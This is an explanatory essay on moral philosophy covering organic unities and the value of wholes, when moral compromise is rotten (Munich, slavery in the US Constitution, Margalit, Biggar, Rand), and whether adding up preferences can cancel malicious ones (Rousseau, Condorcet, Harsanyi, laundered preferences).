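A whole can also defeat the goodness of a part. In *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (2015), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman considers John, who is pleased that Mary is in pain. If John's being pleased is worth 5 and his being pleased at her pain is worth −10, the combination must contribute −15. Mary's pain can't account for this, because John might be wrong that she is in pain. So Chisholm could agree with Bentham that even a cruel man's pleasure is good in itself, and still hold that his gloating is bad.

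### Or does the part change?

Many people would rather say that John's pleasure was never good, because of what he was pleased about. Heathwood compares this with Kant's view that happiness is good only in a person with a good will. If a part's value depends on its context in this way, the combination doesn't need to add or subtract any value.

Thomas Hurka (2003) explains the difference in *Moore in the Middle* with two things that are each worth 5 alone and 15 together. Moore thought that a part keeps the same value wherever it is, so he would leave them at 5 each and add 5 for the combination. On the rival view, one of them might rise from 5 to 10. Both methods can also give the punishment a value of −3. Moore would add the parts, −10 and −4, to 11 for the combination, while his rival could say that the pain itself is worth 7 when the man deserves it, and add that to −10. Hurka (1998)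 argues in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* that the two methods can always reach the same total, although one may express a particular judgment better.

Moore's method seems better for punishment. A decent judge may think a sentence deserved and still be sorry about the pain it will cause. This makes sense if the pain is still worth −4, but if the pain has become good, it is hard to see what she is sorry about. Malicious pleasure favours the rival view, because on Moore's method there is still something good in John's gloating, and Zimmerman can't see anything in it to celebrate.

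Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, defends the rival view by appealing to a link between values and reasons. If nobody has any reason to welcome John's pleasure, it seems odd to insist that it is as good as ever. The paper *Two kinds of holism about values* takes Moore's side. It treats the dispute as a choice about which of two assumptions to reject. The first is that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and the second is that a thing has the same value in every context. Together they rule out any effect of combination, so nobody can sensibly hold both. Moore rejects the first and Dancy the second. The paper argues that Moore's choice avoids multiplying values needlessly and preserves a connection between values and reasons that Dancy himself accepts.

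Zimmerman proposes a way to avoid the choice. He thinks that "John is pleased" leaves out too much to have any value, good or bad. Only a fuller description, such as "John is pleased at Mary's pain", describes something we can evaluate, so the gloating contains no good part that needs to be defeated. He admits that compassion is more difficult, because the compassionate person's pain seems bad even under a brief description. He suggests that having an appropriate emotion may be a further good part, which balances the pain. But he doubts that the dispute matters much, since the two sides usually agree about how good or bad the wholes are.

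### Vices that restrain each other

The same methods can be tried on motives, but the result depends largely on how the two motives are related. In Moore's example of punishment, the wickedness makes the pain deserved, and in compassion the feeling fits its object. According to *Moore in the Middle*, Moore's book contains four principles about such attitudes. It is good to love a good thing for its own sake and to hate an evil thing for its own sake, and it is bad to love an evil thing or to hate a good one.

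Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, adds that the value of an attitude is always smaller in magnitude than the value of the thing it is about. Suppose a man has a malicious impulse worth −10 and is ashamed of it. His shame might be worth 5, bringing the total to −5, but it could never be worth 10 or more. Being ashamed of the impulse is better than not being ashamed, but never having had it would be better still. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, allows that shame may also form an organic whole with the desire it is about. The combination would then add some value, though the evil of the desire may still outweigh it.

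So a bad motive and another that opposes it can form a whole with some value of its own. Moore also admired a defiant hatred of one's own evil dispositions. He thought right action often requires people to suppress an evil impulse, and that this explains why many have equated virtue with reason's control of passion. But shame at one's own malice is not a vice. For two vices to make such a whole, one would have to oppose the other for being bad, and the vices in the earlier examples don't do this.

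The vain soldier stays at the bridge because his friends would despise him for running, not because it would be wrong to abandon the villagers. Each hospital treasurer hates the idea of the other stealing the money only because he wants it himself. If he also can't bear to see his rival happy, he hates something good, and by Moore's principles his opposition adds a third evil to the two men's greed.

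A more promising case comes from what Hurka calls vices of disproportion, in which a person cares too much about one thing compared with another. *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2009) distinguishes these from pure vices, such as malice, and from vices of indifference, such as callousness. For example, a teacher with two pupils might dote on Anne and barely notice Ben. If a year later she dotes on Ben too and treats them equally, her second favouritism seems to have cured the first.

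But the trouble was the gap between her affection for Anne, which was not bad in itself, and her indifference to Ben, and that gap has closed. The soldier's case is different. He cares too much about his own safety compared with the villagers' lives, and too much about being admired. Adding vanity to his fear changes what he does, but the villagers matter no more to him than before, and he now puts two things ahead of them. Kant's objection to mixing vices, that two wrong principles don't add up to a right one, applies to the soldier but not to the teacher.

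It is hard to see what value the opposition between the two treasurers' greed could have apart from its results. Suppose a second hospital also has two greedy treasurers, but each believes that the other is honest, and a very good lock keeps both of them out of the safe. Both hospitals keep their money for ten years. If the opposition had value of its own, the first hospital would be better in some respect than the second. But the treasurers in the first are just as greedy as those in the second, and they care no more about the patients.

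Someone may feel there is at least some justice in two thieves making each other miserable for ten years. If they deserve to be miserable, their frustration might defeat some of the badness of their greed, as pain might defeat some of the badness of a crime. On Moore's view the whole would still be bad. The value would also come from desert, so it wouldn't matter whether the two men were frustrated by each other or by a lock they couldn't open.

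The treasurers don't make a good whole on the rival view either, because one man's greed would have to become less bad in itself when combined with another's. A hospital stuck with one thief may well have a reason to hire a second who hates him, but the reason is to protect its money, and the hospital no longer has that reason once it can afford a good lock.

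## When is it wrong to compromise?

A good lock can't recover stolen money. Suppose the hospital discovers that its two treasurers have taken the whole £100,000 and hidden it well. They offer to return half if the hospital promises not to go to the police. The board accepts because £50,000 will pay to mend the leaking roof, whereas refusing would get the treasurers convicted but leave the roof unrepaired.

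The board still thinks that the hospital owns the whole £100,000 and that the men belong in prison. Zanetti (2011) describes moral compromise in much this way, as agreeing to an option without being entirely convinced of it. Hall (2022), in *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands*, borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between a person's deepest principles and the rules they adopt to put those principles into effect in an imperfect world. He explains that people can bargain over the rules without betraying their principles. Aneurin Bevan, who founded Britain's National Health Service after the Second World War, let some private medicine survive alongside it without having to stop believing in free care for everyone.

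Hall adds that refusing inferior terms can itself be wrong. If Bevan had held out for everything he wanted, he might have kept a clear conscience while patients went on paying doctors' bills. In Hall's view, a politician who refuses to compromise in order to keep a clear conscience is partly responsible for the harm that follows.

### Pragmatic and principled reasons

The board had a pragmatic reason to compromise, since it wanted the money and couldn't get all of it. If someone had found the hiding place that morning, the board would no longer have had that reason. A principled reason would favour meeting opponents part of the way because they sincerely disagree, even if one could defeat them outright.

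May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, doubts that there are any principled reasons for moral compromise in politics. He thinks it is enough to accept such compromise as a necessity without revering it as a virtue. He considers the philosopher George Sher's suggestion that supporters of abortion rights might give up public funding for abortions. A supporter whose opponents haven't convinced her still believes that poor women are entitled to the money, so she needs a reason to give it up. She might do so to win votes or prevent unrest, but *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* classes political expediency and stability as pragmatic reasons.

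*What does morality require when we disagree?* argues by analogy with democracy. We have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions that we disagree with, which is possible only if disagreement can change which position is right, all things considered. If disagreement can do that, it can also give us a principled reason to compromise.

The losers of a vote give way because everyone had an equal say, while a compromise would require the majority to give up something it could have won fairly. Fairness may sometimes require this. If the same 60 villagers outvote the same 40 on all ten questions that come up in a year, the 40 have had an equal say each time and have got nothing. Many people would think the majority ought to give way on a few questions, even if the minority had no means of causing trouble. That looks like a principled reason to compromise, but it depends on the minority's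 repeated defeats, so a single disagreement might not provide one.

### Rotten compromises

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit approves of most compromises, especially those made for peace, but thinks nobody should make a few of them. Margalit (2006), in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, calls these rotten compromises and defines them as agreements that establish or maintain a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. He uses "humiliation" to mean treating human beings as if they were not human. He singles out such regimes because he thinks morality concerns how people should treat one another simply as human beings, so a regime that denies some people's humanity attacks the basis of morality.

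Margalit's first example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Margalit thinks it was rotten because Hitler signed it, not because of its terms. If Walther Rathenau, a foreign minister of the democratic Weimar Republic, had claimed the same land for its three million German speakers, his argument might have been mistaken but wouldn't have been rotten. However, whoever signed the agreement would also govern the Sudetenland. Its Jews and socialists had far more to fear from Hitler's police than they would have had from Rathenau's, so the terms seem rotten too.

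The United States Constitution is a harder case. In 1787 its framers needed the support of states that relied on slavery. The document they agreed on recognised slavery without using the word. It prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and required states to hand back people who had escaped slavery in other states. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison later called it "a covenant with death and an agreement with hell".

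Margalit first asks whether the framers could seriously have considered abolition. He thinks it would be absurd to blame King Hammurabi for accepting slavery in ancient Mesopotamia, but by 1787 some Americans were already abolitionists. He then asks whether the agreement helped to maintain slavery. In hindsight, he thinks the Union probably did more to undermine slavery than to maintain it. But he judges the framers by what they could have believed in good faith at the time, so he considers the compromise rotten if the soundest judgment then was that the Union would prolong slavery.

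Margalit sets a time limit of one generation on a compromise with slavery, even if those who accepted it could reasonably expect the Union to end slavery sooner. He compares people whose lives are sacrificed for their descendants to the Israelites who left Egypt but died in the desert before their children reached the Promised Land. He says the 1808 clause, which let slave imports continue for twenty years, pushed this test to its limit. James Madison admitted that twenty years of imports would do all the mischief anyone could fear, but he defended the clause because imports could have continued forever under the old arrangement. For Margalit, improving on the old arrangement is not enough to justify a rotten compromise, which must be the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation.

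This seems too lenient. The clause set a date after which Congress could stop imports, but it set no date for freeing anybody. A twenty-year-old slave in Virginia could hope for freedom under it only if slavery would wither away without imports, and the enslaved population instead grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, was harsher. He called the recognition of slavery a cockroach in the soup rather than a fly in the ointment, which spoils a thing without destroying it. His exception might still excuse the framers if the alternative was a separate slaveholding nation with no northern states to restrain it. Garrison wanted the North to leave the Union, but nobody knows whether that would have freed anyone sooner.

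### Peace at the price of justice

Margalit is willing to give up a good deal of justice for peace. He imagines that a state called Over-Dog has seized two provinces, Bread and Butter, from its neighbour, Under-Dog. Bread is densely populated, and its people live under brutal military rule. Butter is nearly empty, but it contains Under-Dog's most important cemetery and perhaps some natural gas. Over-Dog offers to return either province if Under-Dog gives up the other for good and removes any claim to it from its school textbooks.

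Margalit thinks that taking the province of Butter would be rotten, because Under-Dog would be agreeing to the continued oppression of its own people, while taking Bread would be merely shabby. Justice requires the return of both provinces, so Under-Dog may refuse. But if it signs the deal for Bread, he thinks that later generations must also keep the promise and not press for Butter, even by peaceful means. He argues that a promise made for lasting peace binds more strongly than an ordinary one, even when made to a bully, because otherwise every peace treaty would be only a ceasefire. He wants more than a modus vivendi, which either side may abandon when the balance of power changes.

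His rule would also suit a conqueror who wanted one province and seized two so he could give one back. Margalit is obviously right that Over-Dog ought to return both, but a state that respected this duty wouldn't have invaded.

### Guilt or regret?

In his article *Compromise*, the theologian Nigel Biggar defines a compromise as a decision that deliberately involves some loss of good, and he lists eight marks of a bad one. The person who makes it may feel no regret, may choose less of a good over more of it, or may choose an inferior good over a superior one. They may break an absolute moral rule. They may abandon a good cause altogether, or suspend it for weak reasons. They may take part in an injustice that is certain, either to gain something trivial or to avoid burdens they could bear. They may also violate a basic principle of justice, as distinct from normal legal procedure.

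Biggar uses the last distinction to defend the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which released paramilitary prisoners in Northern Ireland early. Their convictions stood, and those who broke the terms of their release could go back to prison. He is more doubtful about secret letters that the government sent to republicans in exile. If these promised immunity, the government abandoned justice, and only for one side.

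In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin are more interested in what people are responsible for even when they make a good compromise. They distinguish principals, who commit a wrong together and are each fully responsible for it, from accomplices, who make a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong. The hospital's board is a principal in its deal with the thieves, while the clerk who types it up is at most an accomplice. According to Hall, Lepora and Goodin hold parties to a compromise responsible both for what they agree to do and for what they agree not to do. Some of this will be wrong in itself, and regretting it doesn't reduce their responsibility, but they should still do what is best on balance.

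Both accounts call for regret, but they disagree about what should be regretted. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, say that contributing to wrongdoing can be the right thing to do while still being wrong in itself. Biggar denies this. He argues that if it were ever right to hurt a terrorist to find out where he had planted his bombs, it wouldn't be wrong in that case, and we would need a narrower rule against torture. In his view, the politician who ordered it should regret the pain but has no reason to feel guilty.

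Biggar therefore counts Lepora and Goodin among the defenders of "dirty hands", the idea that politicians must sometimes do wrong in order to do right, and thinks they concede too much to it. In a 1973 essay, Michael Walzer described a candidate who makes a shady deal with a corrupt local boss to win an important election. Walzer thought the candidate might be right to make the deal and still be guilty of a moral wrong. Bernard Williams added that people whom a politician has cheated or used can have a justified grievance even if the politician made the best decision. Hall thinks Lepora and Goodin concede too little to the dirty-hands view, because they leave a politician who does what is best with only regret and so can't explain such grievances.

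In one of Hall's examples, every candidate of a party signs a public pledge to vote against a measure, but after the election many of them vote for it as part of a coalition deal that saves most of their programme. The dirty-hands view seems right about broken pledges like these. Biggar could reply with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker has done nothing wrong but still owes the owner for the furniture, so people can owe something without being guilty. But the voters want the candidates to admit having let them down, not to pay them, and that admission is difficult for anyone who thinks he did them no wrong. Most compromises, however, don't break any pledges. As Hall says, a politician who concedes what he must to get the best available terms for his voters hasn't betrayed them.

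### Food and poison

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand thought that no amount of regret could justify a compromise on principle. In passages collected by the Ayn Rand Institute, she allows people to haggle over a price, because buyer and seller both accept that the buyer must pay. But she thinks a householder who gives a burglar even one teaspoon has surrendered, because he has recognised the burglar's right to his property. She argues that only evil can profit from a compromise with good, just as a compromise between food and poison can only end in death, and that a partial victory encourages the evil side to try for more.

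The 1938 Munich Agreement is a good example of a compromise that was wrong to make. Hitler gave little more than a promise in return for the Sudetenland, which contained Czechoslovakia's border defences. Less than six months later, his army marched into Prague. The agreement gave Britain time to rearm, but it also gave Germany that time.

The abolition of slavery in most of the British Empire doesn't fit Rand's standard. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to go on working for their old masters as "apprentices". By Rand's standard this was far worse than giving a burglar a teaspoon, since Parliament paid the owners for something that had never rightly been theirs. The owners profited, but by 1838 about 800,000 people were free, and many of them might otherwise have died as slaves. If abolitionists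 in Parliament had defeated the act because of the compensation, they would have kept their principles but left people enslaved.

Rand's distinction between principles and details could defend both the payment to slave owners and the Munich agreement. Rand could say that freedom was the principle and the money only a detail, and Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, could have said the same of peace and the Sudetenland. Their effects are a more useful way to tell the two deals apart, because the slave owners couldn't use the money to take people back, whereas Munich left Hitler better able to demand more.

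Lepora and Goodin study the case of aid workers in the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994. Men who had organised the genocide controlled many of the camps and took some of the food. The agencies helped these men by staying, but other refugees might go hungry if they left. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book, praises them for treating complicity as a matter of degree and not always wrong. Their approach suits this case better than Rand's rule does, because the agencies could weigh how much food the killers were taking against how many people would starve without the rest.

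### Meeting halfway

Rand also wrote that "the middle is always evil". Many people make the opposite mistake of thinking it is always fair. The hospital and its thieves met halfway, so the thieves kept £50,000. If they had stolen £200,000, the same split would have left them with £100,000.

The same thing happens in honest trade. In Genesis, Abraham buys a burial place for his wife from a man named Ephron. Margalit supposes that the land is worth 450 shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron. Any price in between benefits both, and the halfway price is 325. But neither man knows what the land is worth to the other, so they are more likely to split the difference between the asking price and the offer. *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values* (Boot, 2020) tells a version in which Ephron asks for 400 and Abraham offers 300, which makes the halfway price 350. Each extra shekel that Ephron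 demands then raises the price by half a shekel.

| Ephron asks | Abraham offers | Halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 350 |
| 600 | 300 | 450 |
| 600 | 100 | 350 |
| 700 | 300 | 500 |

If the two settle halfway between their offers, Ephron can take all of Abraham's gain by asking for 600, although the land is no better than before. Abraham can bring the price back to 350 by offering 100, but then he is being as unreasonable as Ephron. If Ephron asks for 700, the halfway price is more than the land is worth to Abraham, and a sale that could have helped them both falls through.

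A rule of meeting halfway works badly for anyone who states an honest position first. Hall reports a common view that parties to a compromise shouldn't make sham demands just to drop them later. But a politician who reveals at the start how much he would concede may fail the people he represents. Hall thinks political compromise usually dirties somebody's hands, because a politician can rarely satisfy both duties.

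Even when both sides are honest, a compromise may not be worth having, as with the two doctors whose treatments were each safer than anything in between. Margalit repeats a tall story that Levi Eshkol, an Israeli prime minister, loved compromise so much that he asked for half and half when offered tea or coffee. Boot compares the incomes that different policies might produce. The third row, halfway between his egalitarian and high-growth policies, is added here. The last row follows Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the poorest as much as possible.

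| Policy | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| High growth | 100 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Halfway | 150 | 600 | 1,050 |
| Difference principle | 300 | 700 | 1,100 |

Every group does better under the difference principle than it would under a compromise halfway between the two proposals. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two sides that consider only options between their own proposals can miss one that is better for everyone.

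Boot also argues that when values as different as fairness and prosperity conflict, there is often no right balance. Suppose neither the egalitarian policy nor a growth policy seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a version of the growth policy that made people considerably richer would have to be better than the egalitarian one. Often it won't seem better, because the egalitarian policy is still much fairer. In that case the first two policies were not equally good, and no particular gain in prosperity exactly makes up for the loss of fairness. Even if there is an exact balance that we can't measure, reasonable people will put the compromise in different places, and Boot concludes that any choice will be partly arbitrary.

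### Who pays?

An agreement can also suit both parties because it harms someone else, as price-fixing between firms harms their customers. Nobody represented enslaved people at the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, and Foreword Reviews' *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* mentions that Czechoslovak diplomats were kept out of the room during the Munich negotiations. In these cases, the parties' consent is not evidence that the terms are acceptable.

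Another part of the American Constitution shows how misleading a compromise between the parties can be. Slaveholding states wanted to count all their slaves when seats in the House of Representatives were shared out, and many northerners wanted to count none. They agreed to count three-fifths of them. Slaves couldn't vote, so counting more of them only gave their owners more power, and the best figure for the slaves themselves was zero. Yet the agreement may look like a compromise about how far a slave counted as a person.

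The Peace of Vereeniging, which ended the Second Boer War in 1902, had a similar defect. The British agreed to let the defeated Boer republics decide, once they governed themselves again, whether black Africans could vote. Biggar defends this by arguing that the British suspended a good cause rather than abandoned it. They feared that the war would start again, knew that voters at home wouldn't support a long occupation, and hoped to secure African rights later by political means. Biggar notes that the treaty would probably be wrong by Margalit's definition, and thinks this counts against the definition.

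The British and the Boers got their peace, but the hope that Africans would later get the vote was not fulfilled for generations. When the Union of South Africa began in 1910, the former republics still denied Africans the vote, and South Africa held its first election open to all adults in 1994, ninety-two years after the treaty. The British couldn't have foreseen all of this. But they risked little by being too hopeful, because the people who would suffer for it had no vote in London or Pretoria. Under Margalit's one-generation limit, they would at least have had to say when they expected to reconsider African voting rights.

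Biggar and Margalit also disagree about Yalta, where in 1945 the Allies agreed to send Soviet citizens back to Stalin, who had many of them executed. Margalit thinks the Allies knew what would happen and acted out of expediency. Biggar replies that they could only suspect it, that many of the returning men had fought for the Nazis, and that the Allies needed Stalin to defeat Germany. He asks whether it was wrong to give Stalin the benefit of the doubt, though this was much easier for the Allies because the people they sent back bore the risk.

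Generosity to an opponent can do similar harm. Hall cites the philosopher Anton Ford, who doubts that politicians should make concessions that neither strategy nor the balance of power requires, because the people they represent have to live with the result. This makes principled compromise harder to defend in politics than between friends, who give up only what is theirs. The hospital board's compromise could also harm others, because the board got back half of its money by promising to keep quiet about two thieves, who can now apply for jobs at another hospital.

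## Does adding up preferences cancel the bad ones?

A compromise can leave out the people it will harm. Aggregating everyone's preferences into one choice at least includes them. It may also seem to deal with bad motives without anyone having to argue about them. If two people's greed pulls the result in opposite directions, perhaps the two cancel and leave something decent.

In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible* of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the will of all, which is only a sum of private wills, from the general will, which considers only the common interest. He wrote that if you take away from the private wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", the general will remains.

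Scholars still argue about what he meant, but an example shows one way it could work. Three villagers are considering building a road. Each would gain 1 because the doctor could reach them faster. The first villager owns a quarry and would also make 5 by selling stone. The second keeps an inn on the old road and would lose 4 in trade, and the third would lose 1 because the road would cross her garden.

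| | Common interest | Private interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry owner | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Innkeeper | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Gardener | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The private interests cancel, and the remaining 3 is the common interest. (A show of hands wouldn't find it, because the quarry owner would vote for the road, the innkeeper would vote against it and the gardener wouldn't care.)

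Now suppose the quarry owner makes the innkeeper his partner, so that each would gain 5 privately. The total rises to 12, of which 9 is private. This road is still worth building, but the partners could also get a bad one built. If the road fouled the well and harmed each villager by 1, the total would be −3 without the partnership but −3 + 9 = 6 with it.

Rousseau disliked factions for this reason. He wanted citizens to be well informed but not to communicate with one another while deciding, and he complained that once people form associations, there are only as many votes as associations. He thought that if a state must have them, it should have as many as possible and keep them equal. In a footnote included in SparkNotes' *Book II, Chapter III*, he quotes the Marquis d'Argenson's remark that two private interests come to agree by opposing a third.

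Even without factions, the private interests in the village cancelled only because the numbers happened to match. In a large population they are more likely to cancel roughly, if they are independent and as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it. Suppose 10,000 citizens each have a common interest of 1 and a private interest of +5 or −5, decided by a coin toss. The private interests will typically add up to about 500 either way, which is small compared with the total common interest of 10,000. But if a shared prejudice makes them average −2, they add up to −20,000 and defeat the proposal, as they would with any number of voters.

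### Mistakes and motives

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a related result in 1785, now called the jury theorem. It concerns questions that have a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the votes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

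This result requires people to vote independently, just as Rousseau's argument requires that they not communicate. If 51 of the 101 voters copy their leader, the majority is right only when he is, so its chance of being right falls back to 60 per cent. Adding voters also makes the majority less likely to be right if people are usually wrong. When each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

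The theorem gives some support to Rousseau's hope, but only where voters err through ignorance. Independent mistakes tend to fall on both sides of a question, so they can cancel out. Someone who votes to drive a foreign family out of town because he hates them hasn't made a mistake about the common interest, since he wasn't considering it. If his neighbours hate them too, they will all vote the same way. Rousseau largely ruled out such a case, because he held that the people is often deceived but never corrupted.

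### Why add?

Rousseau talked about sums without explaining why anyone should add wills together. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave a reason. He measured utility, the strength of a person's preferences, by the gambles the person would accept. If someone is indifferent between a bicycle and a coin toss for a car or nothing, the bicycle's utility is halfway between the other two. His aggregation theorem then needs three premises:

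- Each person's preferences among gambles are consistent in the way that expected utility theory requires, so a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- Society's preferences are consistent in the same way.
- Society is indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, and it favours a change whenever somebody wants it and nobody objects.

It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

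*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *aₙuₙ*

where *u*₁ is the first person's utility, *a*₁ is the positive weight it gets, and so on. The theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal. That takes a further argument, and some way of comparing one person's utility with another's.

According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome found it unintuitive that the premises lead to a sum. A coin toss helps show why they do. Suppose heads gives A 10 and B nothing, and tails does the reverse. Each expects 5, so each is indifferent between the toss and a certain 5. Society must then be indifferent too, so the average of *W*(10, 0) and *W*(0, 10) must equal *W*(5, 5). The same must hold for every such gamble, and only a weighted sum meets that requirement. Someone who cares about equality may want to reject a premise here, because the toss is sure to leave either A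 or B with nothing.

Nothing in the premises concerns where a person's utility comes from. They require consistency and respect for unanimity, and sadists can be both consistent and unanimous. Imagine ten spectators who would each gain 1 from watching a cruelty that would cost its victim 8. With equal weights, the sum is

10 × 1 − 8 = 2,

so the cruelty is worthwhile. Some pluses and minuses have cancelled, as Rousseau wanted, but what is left over is a reason to hurt someone.

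Changing the weights only postpones the problem. If the victim counts double, the sum falls to 10 − 16 = −6, but seven more spectators raise it to 1. The victim's own malicious wishes, if he has any, would also count double.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) recounts the economist Amartya Sen's version of the objection. In one society, the government taxes a rich man to help a poor man. In another, it lets the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure. Sen assumes that each man's utility is the same in both societies, so anyone who judges by utility alone must say that the two societies are equally good.

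The British philosopher R. M. Hare defended adding up preferences. He accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all their suffering, it ought to be satisfied, but he said that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. Ordinary moral feelings, he argued, were not made for far-fetched cases. Chang replies that the desire needn't be intense if enough people share it. He also gives less far-fetched cases, in which the satisfaction of racists or xenophobes might just tip the balance in favour of segregation or a tighter border. Hare hoped that institutions could persuade people to give up their harmful pleasures. But as Chang says, we would oppose genocide even if we knew that nobody's prejudices would ever change.

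### Taking the malice out

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi himself excluded all clearly antisocial preferences from the sum, naming those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. On this view, a spiteful man still belongs to the moral community, but his spiteful preferences do not count.

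The political philosopher Robert Goodin named this kind of exclusion in *Laundering preferences* (1986). He complained that if we look only at utilities, we can't tell the benefit of feeding a starving man from that of indulging the same man's sadism. Laundering preferences means removing or discounting some of them before adding them up. Goodin called the rules that do this input filters. A constitutional right, by contrast, leaves the preferences alone and forbids certain results.

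The spectators show why Chang wants to remove such preferences altogether.

| How much the spectators' pleasure counts | Ten spectators | Seventeen spectators |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 2 | 9 |
| By half | −3 | 0.5 |
| Not at all | −8 | −8 |

Counting the pleasure at half weight protects the victim from a crowd of ten but not a crowd of seventeen. Only the last row has the same result for a crowd of any size.

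Other common ways of correcting preferences protect the victim less. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, proposed counting informed preferences, those a person would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. In this sense, a man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong drug prefers the one that would cure him. But the spectators may already know what they are watching, so their informed preferences may be the same as their actual ones. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would ignore a concern for other people's welfare, kind or malicious, when it doesn't affect one's own happiness. That would exclude the preference of a man who wants his enemy to suffer but gets no pleasure from it, but the spectators' preferences would still count because they enjoy watching.

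### What should a filter remove?

Excluding malicious preferences doesn't exclude greedy ones. Suppose the ten people bear the victim no ill will, but each gains 1 by making him work for them without pay, and he again loses 8. The sum is still 2, and there is no antisocial preference to remove that would change it. Anyone who thinks this is about as bad as the cruelty objects to adding up preferences for a reason that has little to do with motives, and needs to give the victim a right.

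Some wishes are also hard to classify. Harsanyi excluded envy and resentment, but a tenant who resents his landlord's new carriage may be envious, or may think that his rent paid for it. A filter that excluded his resentment as antisocial might also exclude a fair complaint. And if the victim of the cruelty is a murderer and the spectators are the families of the people he killed, they may want him to suffer because they think he deserves it. Moore's view of deserved pain might give their wish some weight, but someone who cares only about deterrence would count it no more than the sadists', so whoever designs the filter has to choose between these views.

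Experiments show that spite is real and hard to classify. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games in which people can pay to make others worse off, and distinguishes the spite seen in these games from punishment for breaking a social norm. The distinction is sensible, but a person who pays a pound to destroy two of a stranger's pounds may have either motive, and the choice alone won't show which.

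The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, about one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school may have a personal preference for segregation because it improves his chances, and an external one because he despises black people. Dworkin would count only personal preferences, which would exclude kindness as well as malice. Suppose two patients need the same hospital bed and each would gain 5 from it, but one has six fond relatives who would each gain 1. If we count the relatives, the popular patient wins by 11 to 5. Dworkin thought a person's chances shouldn't depend on how much other people like him. His rule also avoids the need to decide which wishes are malicious, but it would still count the white applicant's wish for fewer competitors.

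Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting, which denies people equal respect. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that ignoring these preferences looks like undercounting, because it denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang sides with Hart on this argument, because counting them seems like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count.

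Dworkin had a better argument. Utilitarians add up preferences because they believe that everyone's preferences matter equally. A Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarians can't be neutral about this wish, because it contradicts their reason for adding up preferences. But as Chang observes, the argument would also exclude the political wishes of anyone who isn't a utilitarian, including followers of Rawls. Chang doesn't think a utilitarian would contradict herself by counting such wishes anyway, though she would then be carrying out popular views she believes are false.

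### Does the filter do all the work?

Laundering can also conflict with the theorem it is meant to rescue. Suppose two neighbours burn rubbish under each other's windows. Each loses 1 unit of utility from the smoke but gains 2 from the other's discomfort, so both prefer two bonfires to none. Under Harsanyi's third premise, society should prefer them too. But if laundering removes the gains from spite, the two bonfires have a total value of −2, and society must reject them even though both neighbours prefer them.

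Chang would let the neighbours have their bonfires. He gives unanimous preferences priority and brings in fairness only when somebody wants its protection, as the victim of the spectators surely would. Harsanyi could instead apply his premises to the preferences that remain after laundering. The mathematics would still work, but the premises would no longer require society to follow what its members actually want. He remarked in 1955 that replacing people's preferences with the ones they ought to have would deprive his premises of most of their individualistic meaning. In *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) objects for similar reasons to Harsanyi leaving out rash or excited choices, and thinks this makes the theory inconsistent and a possible threat to liberty.

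So a filter does assume part of the moral standard that adding was supposed to supply, which means we can't get morality from preferences alone. A filter could still help with the smaller aim of making particular decisions, because we can know that a sadist's pleasure is no reason to hurt anyone without knowing how to divide a budget between roads and schools. We could filter out the sadist's preference and divide the budget by adding up the preferences that remain. But the victim's protection would then come from the filter and not from the adding.

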